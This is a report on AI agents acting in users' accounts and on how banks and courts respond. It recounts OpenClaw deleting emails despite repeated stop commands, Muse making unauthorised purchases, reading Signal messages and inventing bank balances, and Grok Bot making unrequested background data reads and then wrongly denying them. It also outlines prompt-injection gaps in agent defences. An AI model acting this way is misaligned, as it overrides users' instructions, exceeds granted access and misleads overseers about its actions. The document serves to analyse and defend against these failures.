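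The protection lowered the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving certain actions, and by 13.9 points when it refused them. It also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list let 39.9 per cent of data thefts succeed. Because the record of past actions covers only one session, an attacker can have the agent read a document in one session and send it in the next. This gap is serious for agents with lasting memory, which is where ZombieAgent planted its instructions.

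Limits like these are not yet common in software for building agents. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen and found nothing that confines a hijacked agent to its task. The connector standard MCP did better, since its tokens work only for a particular server, but it doesn't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi's own checks took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, so speed is not a good reason to leave such limits out.

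### Approvals that nobody reads

When the rules can't determine whether an action is safe, these designs ask the user. But if nearly every request is legitimate, a habit of approving without reading does no harm until an attack comes. Security researchers call this confirmation fatigue. The CaMeL paper lists it among the design's limitations, and Willison notes that it can affect careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

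Using several agents makes the problem worse, since each can produce requests faster than a person can consider them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, examines failures including "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Chrome's critic and gating function can refuse an action without involving the user, so users can save their attention for payments and messages. Muruaga suggests setting the threshold so that fewer than 15 per cent of actions need approval. That still seems high, since a task of 40 actions could produce five requests.

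The wording of a request also matters. Users may approve "Allow this purchase?" by reflex, but a request that lists the seller's name, the price and the delivery address gives them something to check. In Muruaga's design, an approval covers one exact action and expires, so a hijacked agent can't get permission for a $40 kettle and use it to buy a $400 one. This doesn't protect a user who approves the $400 kettle without looking, but a fixed spending limit would.

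Broad tasks are harder to protect. If a user tells an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email asks, the instructions have to come from the email, so CaMeL can't write a plan without reading it. A gating function also has little basis for calling any site irrelevant. When a dot has no assignment, there is no task to check its actions against. OpenAI's read-only limit on idle dots makes sense because it doesn't require guessing what the user would want.

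## OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bot: actions the user did not ask for

An agent can also do harm in its owner's accounts when nobody is attacking it. In 2026 one agent deleted a researcher's mail, another booked an Airbnb stay without permission, and a third tried to read company data overnight. All three were connected to people's own accounts, unlike the test agents in Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure, which had acted on government websites.

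### Summer Yue's deleted mail

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on a Mac mini. After it had handled a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, she connected it to her main one. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

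The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue typed "Do not do that," then "Stop don't do anything," and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", according to HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day*, but the agent kept going. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes.

Yue blamed context compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Yue's main inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out her instruction to ask first and wait, so the agent continued the task without it. The test inbox was presumably too small to need a summary, in which case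 weeks of good behaviour there could not have revealed the problem.

This is Yue's own diagnosis, and the press coverage includes no log that confirms it. Her screenshots show the agent admitting that it broke her instruction and apologising, but models apologise for almost anything when someone complains, so that is poor evidence of the cause.

Either way, her instruction was only a sentence in the model's input, which a summary could omit. A fixed rule in ordinary software, such as read-only access to the mail or a hold on each deletion, would stay in force whatever the summary left out. Her attempts to stop the agent by chat had the same weakness, because a message works only if the model processes and follows it. Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model, and she could do it because the agent ran on a computer she could reach quickly. The owner of an agent in a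 company's cloud has to rely on whatever stop button the company provides.

Yue may not have lost any email permanently. HackerNoon describes the messages as "bulk-trashed", and Gmail normally keeps mail in the trash for 30 days. The coverage doesn't mention whether she restored the messages.

### Muse before and after its launch

Income Magazine's *Meta lansează un agent AI care poate trimite emailuri* reports that Muse, Meta's consumer agent, was inspired by OpenClaw. Each user's agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud) and can connect to mail, calendars, payments and health data. Meta postponed the launch from April to September to improve security. In one internal test, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday reportedly got around its safeguards and exposed personal photos from iCloud.

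In another test before the launch, Muse changed a user's password without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided in August to release Muse despite the risks because a startup's rival agent was quickly gaining popularity. Meta disputes that the rival was the reason and points to its months of delay. After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a Facebook Marketplace seller without permission.

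The largest collection of complaints comes from a Reuters investigation published on 18 November 2026. According to the Straits Times version, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done without being asked. Many of the posts came from an employee group for reporting faults to the developers. Such a collection can show what goes wrong but not how often. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by then, so even a rare fault could have affected thousands of people.

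Meta called the examples "isolated incidents". *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also said employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Customers may therefore never have encountered some of these faults. Reuters reports reproducing only one of the behaviours, Muse's access to messages in the encrypted messaging app Signal. The evidence for the purchases and the strange messages consists of employees' written accounts.

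### How Muse read Signal messages

One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. She said she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

Reuters tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and from the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Muse read the Signal messages without using Connector, its official tool for linking other apps. On an Android phone, it took the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities operate their computers. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

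The testers asked Muse to read the messages, so they confirmed that it could access them but not that it would read them unasked. The account of the unprompted reminder still depends on the employee's post.

International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Muse did not break Signal's encryption. End-to-end encryption makes a message unreadable while it travels between devices. The recipient's device has to decrypt the message to display it, and the operating system then controls which other programs can read it. By default, iPhones prevent apps from reading each other's data, a restriction called sandboxing. Android and macOS allow broader exceptions with the user's consent.

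Meta says its users did agree. Android users have to opt in to notification access, and Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in the settings. Google also said that people "must deliberately grant permissions". The colleague who found the permission on by default remembered it differently, but people often tap through setup screens without reading them. Meta may therefore be right that it asked, even if its users never meant to share their Signal messages. Someone who lets an app see notifications may not realise that this includes the text of private messages, or that an agent will look there when it has no connector for the app.

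### An argument over one columnist's Mac

Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had similarly complained in September that Muse copied 187,000 lines of messages from his Mac while Full Disk Access was off, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026). That setting lets an app read almost everything on a Mac, including mail, messages and browsing history.

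Meta replied that Muse can read Apple's Messages app only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*. Aten said he had explicitly declined the connector and later found it switched on. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found the story confusing because Aten had not clearly described the circumstances. The developer Jeff Johnson said Aten had granted the access without admitting it even to himself.

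If Aten is right about his settings, Muse has a serious security flaw, because it got past one of the Mac's main protections. If Meta is right, a professional technology columnist did not know what he had switched on, which is easy to believe given how the setting works. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, explains that an app can't request Full Disk Access through a standard dialog, so each developer has to write instructions for finding the switch deep in the system settings. The permission is also all or nothing. Tsai's spam filter needs only the user's mail, but the setting also gives it access to messages and browser history. The user has no way to see afterwards what an app read.

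### An Airbnb booking and a dog's insurance

One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had mistakenly signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, which cites Ars Technica. Employees also reported that Muse had made up the prices of things they bought, which cost them money, and had told users about purchases that never happened.

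The coverage doesn't establish whether Muse asked either owner to confirm before committing the money. "Without permission" suggests it didn't for the Airbnb stay. In the insurance case, Muse may have chosen the plan alone, or the owner may have approved it without noticing the price. A fixed spending limit of, say, $250 a month would have blocked the insurance payment either way.

Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what their agent does. A user who wants a refund therefore has to persuade Airbnb or the insurer, whose records show that the order came from the user's own account.

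### Bank balances of unknown origin

Another employee was using Muse to check fishing weather and tides when it also told him that he had $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never told it about a bank account and feared that it was sending him somebody else's balances. Muse sent colleagues messages about a childcare request, career advice and product orders that had nothing to do with them. It offered to write to the seller of a coffee table for one colleague, then said it had drawn on details of a delivery that didn't seem to be that person's.

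Muse might have mixed up its customers' conversations, in which case these employees were reading strangers' private data, or it might have made everything up. In early November a member of Meta's Superintelligence team argued that Muse had made it up, according to *Meta's Muse read Signal messages and invented purchases, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026). Muse has built-in prompts that push it to write to users between sessions, and it appeared to invent things to write about. The team member said the inventions "bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Some users had received updates on imaginary bitcoin holdings.

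This explanation is plausible because a model told to send an update will often send one even when it has no news. An amount that is exact to the cent isn't evidence against it, since a model can make up $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. Muse's remark about the coffee table is equally weak evidence of a leak, because the model may have made that up too.

Ma writes that the messages were confirmed as hallucinations (inventions by the model) but doesn't say who confirmed this, and Reuters could not establish whether the information was real. Meta says it isolates each user's agent on its own virtual machine, which should make a mix-up less likely, but outsiders can't check this. In late September, a member of the team described a similar complaint as a glitch that Meta resolved the same day, yet the bank balances appeared in November. Meta could check whether the same details appear in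 other customers' conversations. Publishing the result would be more convincing than its assurance that the messages were invented.

### What Apple and Signal changed

Apple announced in October that it would tighten Full Disk Access, and in mid-November it gave developers a test version of the changes in macOS 27.3 beta 2. Under macOS 27.2, one setting let an app read and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apple split that setting into "Accessibility", for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", for programs that automate other apps. With the override setting, a user can let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages, or make it ask every time. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling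 another. For Full Disk Access, a new approval screen encourages users to choose particular folders instead of sharing the whole Mac.

For most people, the update had not closed the route Muse used to read Signal on the Mac, although Reuters reported that it had "effectively closed the pathway". The update was still in testing around the start of December, according to appgefahren's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 ist da*. It also covers only new requests, and existing permissions stay valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Someone who set up Muse in September will keep the old, broad permission after updating unless they find and revoke it. Some testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the new indicator, which one called "super annoying".

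Signal responded on 20 November by blocking screenshots by default on iPhones with iOS 27. On supported Android phones, it turns on the same protection when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Signal designed this mainly against the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini. It would not have stopped either method Muse used in the tests. Other companies' agents can still read Android notifications, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*, and Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, acknowledged that the app can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac. The protection also covers only one end of a conversation. If the employee's sister had an agent that read her screen, the employee's own settings would not stop it.

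Whittaker called Meta's release of Muse "technologically reckless". She has a competing interest because Signal is a rival of Meta's WhatsApp, but the tests don't depend on her opinion. She wants operating systems to let any app declare itself off limits to agents and to enforce that choice. Apple and Google told Reuters that they were considering changes to give people more control. A bank can refuse an agent access to its website, as Schwab has done with Muse, but Signal can't keep an agent out this way because the agent reads messages on the user's device after Signal has delivered them.

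### Grok Bot's background checks

Muse wrote to people between sessions because its developers had instructed it to. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (often still called xAI), tried to read people's connected apps between sessions for a similar reason. The evidence comes from NewCore, which sells a gateway for controlling agents. It sits between an agent and a company's apps and can hold each request until the account's owner approves it by phone.

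NewCore reports in *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) that two Grok Bots on its employees' accounts made 31 requests in five days without being asked. They tried to open Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, GitHub and Notion, sometimes while the owner's laptop was closed. A gateway blocked every request, so the bots read nothing.

The first bot tried to access the calendar about four hours after setup, then again an hour later and the next morning. NewCore connected a second bot to check the finding. The second bot's owner gave it some work one afternoon and approved each read separately. The bot offered to turn parts of the work into routines, such as a morning review and a nightly count of code changes. He declined four such offers, and the bot promised to stop making them. Their last conversation ended at 4:14 p.m., according to SocialMag's *Grok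 Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié*. At 7:46 the next morning, his phone showed a request to read his calendar, followed by requests for his other apps.

The headline on Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* described the bot as "told four times to stop". More precisely, the owner had refused four recurring tasks, and the requests came from a separate feature in which SpaceXAI's servers periodically woke the bot to look through connected apps for useful things to do. Neither a refusal in the chat nor any setting available at the time switched this feature off. Yue's agent received her instruction and apparently lost it, whereas the Grok Bot owner's refusals probably never reached the part of the system that started the checks.

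When its owner asked, the bot wrongly said it had made no requests. NewCore thinks the model probably couldn't see them, because background sessions don't appear in the chat history it can consult. Only the gateway's log showed what the bot had done, so asking an agent is not a reliable way to find out what it did overnight.

SpaceXAI's support team confirmed to NewCore that the checks were an intended feature. NewCore contacted support on 4 November, and eight days later a switch appeared that lets administrators turn the checks off, according to UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*. The checks remain on by default. SpaceXAI did not answer emails from Ars Technica.

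NewCore profits when companies worry about unsupervised agents, and its press release also advertises the gateway. But SpaceXAI confirmed the behaviour and changed the product, so the main finding doesn't depend on trusting NewCore. Whether the requests were "unauthorized", as NewCore describes them, is more debatable, because the owners had connected these apps to the bot, and in most products that connection counts as authorisation. The requests broke NewCore's rule that every read needs fresh approval. A customer without such a gateway would not have had that rule, and the reads would have gone through unnoticed.

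All 31 requests were attempts to read, although the same connections allowed the bots to send email, change calendar events and post on Slack, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*. A read-only limit like the one on OpenAI's idle dots would prevent a repeat of Yue's deletions, but the agent could still read an attacker's email when the owner is unlikely to be watching. Agents can also expose private data without an attacker. In October, a technology executive who had connected his bank account to Grok Bot discovered that it had posted his banking details in a company Slack channel.

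### Undoing the harm, and doing it by hand

The table compares each harm with what the owner, or a thief, could have done in the same account without an agent.

| What happened | Could the owner undo it? | Could a person have caused it by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails | Probably, while they were in the trash | Yes, with one careless bulk deletion |
| Muse read Signal messages | No, revoking the permission only prevents further reading | A thief with the unlocked device could read them |
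| Muse booked a non-refundable stay | Only if the host or Airbnb agreed | Yes, by booking in haste |
| Muse chose insurance at $888 a month | Future payments yes, past ones perhaps | Yes, by picking the wrong plan |
| Muse gave a seller the user's address | No | Yes |
| Muse reported strangers' bank balances, if they were real | No | No, a person's own account doesn't show other customers' data |
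| Muse reported invented balances | Yes, by checking with the bank | No |
| Grok Bot posted banking details in Slack | Partly, since colleagues may have read them | Yes, by pasting into the wrong channel |
| Grok Bot tried to read work apps | The gateway blocked it, so there was nothing to undo | A thief in the account could read them |

People make most of these mistakes themselves too, but an agent's owner may learn about a wrong booking only from the receipt. Yue caught her agent while it was still deleting mail, but the owners of the Grok Bots would have learned nothing without the gateway.

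The delay in noticing a mistake can cost more than the mistake itself. The wrong insurance plan costs the dog's owner an extra $688 if he reads his first bill and cancels, but $8,256 if he doesn't notice for a year.

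## US banks and Amazon: whose permission an agent needs

The bank or shop that runs an account may never have agreed to admit an agent, even if the account's owner connected it, as the owners of Muse and the Grok Bots did. In October 2026 several large US banks said they would stop outside agents from logging in as their customers, and Amazon was already in court over a similar practice.

### Agents inside bank accounts

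*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October, reported that major US banks had detected outside AI agents working in customers' accounts. In most cases the customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for.

Reuters confirmed part of this the same day. Two people told Reuters that banks were blocking agents from accounts and transactions, according to Gulf News. An industry source added that banks usually spot such transactions, and that access isn't automatically unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Neither news organisation found confirmed customer losses. Mills' sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking agents, but a spokesperson denied that the bank had seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements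 can be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution.

The weakest claim in the story is that some agents exceeded their instructions. A bank can see what an agent does but not what its user asked for, and an agent that calls customer service about a fee may be doing what its user wanted.

Charles Schwab gave one of the few figures. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the brokerage was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is very few for a firm that holds $13.3 trillion for its clients, but it includes only attempts by agents that Schwab recognised.

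### One password, four possible users

When someone logs in with the right password, a bank has to consider at least four possibilities.

| Who is using the password | Did the customer want the login? | Did the customer want the payment? | What the bank may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes | Yes | A familiar device and human typing |
| An agent doing as asked | Yes | Yes | Automated clicks, perhaps from an AI company's cloud |
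| A hijacked agent | Yes | No | The same as for the agent doing as asked |
| A thief | No | No | Perhaps an unfamiliar device, or automated clicks |

National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that an agent using the customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail. Requiring a one-time code as a second factor adds little, because the customer can pass the code to the agent. The code then proves that the customer took part in the login, but not that they wanted any of the payments that followed.

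Agents make fraud harder to detect because an automated login is no longer such a strong sign of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank flags 100 automated logins a day and 90 of them come from thieves. If customers' agents add 900 harmless logins, the bank flags 1,000 and only 9 per cent come from thieves. Locking every flagged account would then shut out 910 harmless users a day to stop 90 thieves, but if the bank stopped treating automation as suspicious, those thieves would be harder to catch.

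Meta says it is developing Poppy, a protocol that would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help a bank distinguish agents from people, provided that criminals couldn't copy the signal. But a hijacked agent would send the same signal as one following its user's instructions.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. If the bank showed the payee and amount on a device the agent couldn't control, the customer could stop a hijacked agent's payment, and the bank wouldn't need to work out who was using the password.

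### What each bank allows

| Institution | Agent logging in with the customer's password | What it allows or plans instead |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not permitted | Read-only data through open-banking providers such as Plaid, with no date for direct access by agents |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked, according to Mills' sources | No alternative reported |
| Citi | Not permitted | Limited read-only access through certain open-banking providers |
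| Bank of America | Restricted | Rules on liability, which it is drafting with agent developers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Planned connections that can read balances and research but can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November 2026 | |

The open-banking providers in the table pass account data to other apps with the customer's permission. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already get their data this way.

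Schwab plans to build its connections on MCP, the standard for attaching tools to agents. MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to withhold the permission to move money to keep agents from doing it. Schwab could grant that permission later without replacing the connection.

### What read-only access leaves open

A read-only connection is much safer than a shared password because it gives the agent no credential that can move money, but it doesn't fully close any of the four routes to harm.

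| Route | What read-only access prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen access | A thief who takes the connection's token can't send money with it | The thief can read the records, and a stolen password still works |
| Prompt injection | A hijacked agent can't pay the attacker from the account | It can leak the records, or spend with a card saved at a shop |
| Misuse | Nobody can use the connection to move stolen money | A thief can use the records to plan a fraud |
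| Unintended action | The agent can't pay the wrong bill from the account | It can misreport a balance or send it to the wrong person |

Mint also cautions that read-only access doesn't solve every security problem, because customers still need control over who sees their data. A list of payments can reveal someone's employer, landlord and doctor, and a caller pretending to be from the bank could use those details to sound more convincing.

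Read-only access also works only if customers accept its limits. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills may give it their password, and then the bank has to detect the agent again.

### Who pays when an agent sends money

Banks have begun to write terms that make customers bear the risk of using agents. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. From 1 January 2027, Chase will treat everything an agent does as authorised if the customer gave it access. Citi also makes customers responsible for agents' mistakes, according to The Blaze (2026), though it doesn't permit agents to log in. According to *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026), JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called this a "liability transfer" that customers should understand.

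A contract can't settle the matter alone, because federal law forbids contracts that waive a customer's rights under Regulation E, the rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The rule has long limited what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft, and $500 if they report it later. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose more.

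Under Regulation E, a transfer counts as unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. If the customer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer have permission, even if they do more than the customer allowed. For example, if a customer lends a relative a card and PIN to withdraw $50 and the relative takes $500, the customer bears the loss. A transfer by someone who obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery does count as unauthorised.

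### A $2,400 transfer

Suppose Dana gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a $140 electricity bill. The agent instead sends $2,400 to an account she has never heard of, and she reports it the next day. If the transfer was unauthorised, she loses at most $50. Otherwise, she loses the full $2,400 unless she can recover it from the recipient or the AI company. Whether the transfer was unauthorised may depend on why the agent sent the money.

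| What went wrong | Dana's argument | The bank's argument | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | She never approved this payment | She gave the agent her password | Probably the bank's favour, but untested for software |
| Hidden text in the bill hijacked the agent | A criminal caused the payment, and she gave the criminal nothing | The agent made the payment, and she had let it in | Unsettled |
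| A thief copied the password from the AI company and logged in | She gave the thief nothing | She shared the password against the bank's rules | Dana has the stronger case |
| The agent paid after Dana had told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Her notice ended its permission | The bank couldn't tell the agent from her | Dana has the stronger case |

The rule was written with people in mind, and it isn't clear that software is a "person other than the customer". If it isn't, a bank can argue that Dana made the payment herself with a faulty tool. If the company behind the agent counts as that person, the exception applies because Dana gave the company her password. Both readings seem to leave her with the loss when the agent makes an ordinary mistake.

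The hijacking case is harder because two comparisons lead to opposite results. If the attacker is like a thief who tricked Dana out of her password, the bank should refund her. But the attacker never had the password and only deceived the agent, which did. That looks more like a scam in which the customer is persuaded to send the money herself, and Regulation E generally doesn't cover such payments.

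If Dana sued, the bank would have to prove that the transfer was authorised. Its records would show little except a valid login, and the AI company would hold the best evidence of what she had asked for. The bank could also rely on terms like those of Wells Fargo, and a court would then have to decide whether those terms waive a right that the law protects. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to National Law Review.

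National Law Review advises banks to give customers a real way to withdraw an agent's permission, including help with changing credentials. Customers who have shared a password should both tell the bank that the agent's permission has ended, which affects who pays for later transfers, and change the password, which may prevent those transfers.

### The case for the customer's choice

David Sacks, a technology founder and investor, argued days after the Axios report that most of the activity it described was customers sharing passwords so agents could act for them. This might break a bank's terms, he wrote, but "these are in no way cyberattacks." He wants banks to support agents that their customers direct, and he cites American Express as a model because Muse users can connect to it and then limit and revoke the agent's access. Sacks accepts read-only access as an interim step, but he says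 full access with a customer's password is in "a different risk category."

Both he and the banks would rather customers use limited connections than share their passwords. They differ mainly over how soon an agent should be able to move money. A long delay may make customers less safe, because those who can't get an approved connection may keep sharing their passwords.

The banks have a commercial reason to wait. Checking accounts pay about 0.1 per cent interest on average, while some online accounts pay between 3.3 and 5 per cent. An agent could move a customer's money to a higher-paying account without being reminded, and one estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, calls the fear "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly.

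PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping tool, called Smart Cash. The security problem is still real, but a bank that offers its own agent and blocks others is protecting its deposits as well as its customers.

A federal rule could have settled part of this dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in October 2024, requiring banks to share account data with third parties that their customers had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. The bureau has not yet decided who counts as a customer's representative or whether banks may charge for access.

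### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, in customers' logged-in accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, and Amazon said it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a human's.

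In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

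Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have a point, because Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, but researchers had shown that a web page could take over Comet's agent while the user was logged in to other sites.

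In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. An earlier case brought by Facebook seemed to support her. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had given that third party their passwords, according to Mondaq.

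The order was on hold during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit overturned it on 4 August. Its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. Comet's agent is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. The browser on the user's computer requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from that computer and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon themselves.
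4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with Perplexity's help.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, had raised a related concern about journalists and researchers, whose tools often work through accounts that volunteers share with them.

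The ruling is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence or another civil wrong. The ruling also depends heavily on step 3, and Ropes & Gray warns that a system whose own servers contact the website may get a different result. That could matter a great deal for ChatGPT Work, dots and Muse, which can operate websites from computers in their makers' clouds. A bank suing the maker of such an agent would have a better argument than Amazon had against Comet.

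The ruling may also have moved some of the legal risk to users. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon has already suspended some customers' accounts, though it later reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

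On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September. It said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

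*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reports that, in the latest ruling, a federal judge in California narrowed Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. If it shows that Perplexity's servers contact the store directly when the assistant runs on those devices, the argument that won the August appeal would not protect Perplexity there.
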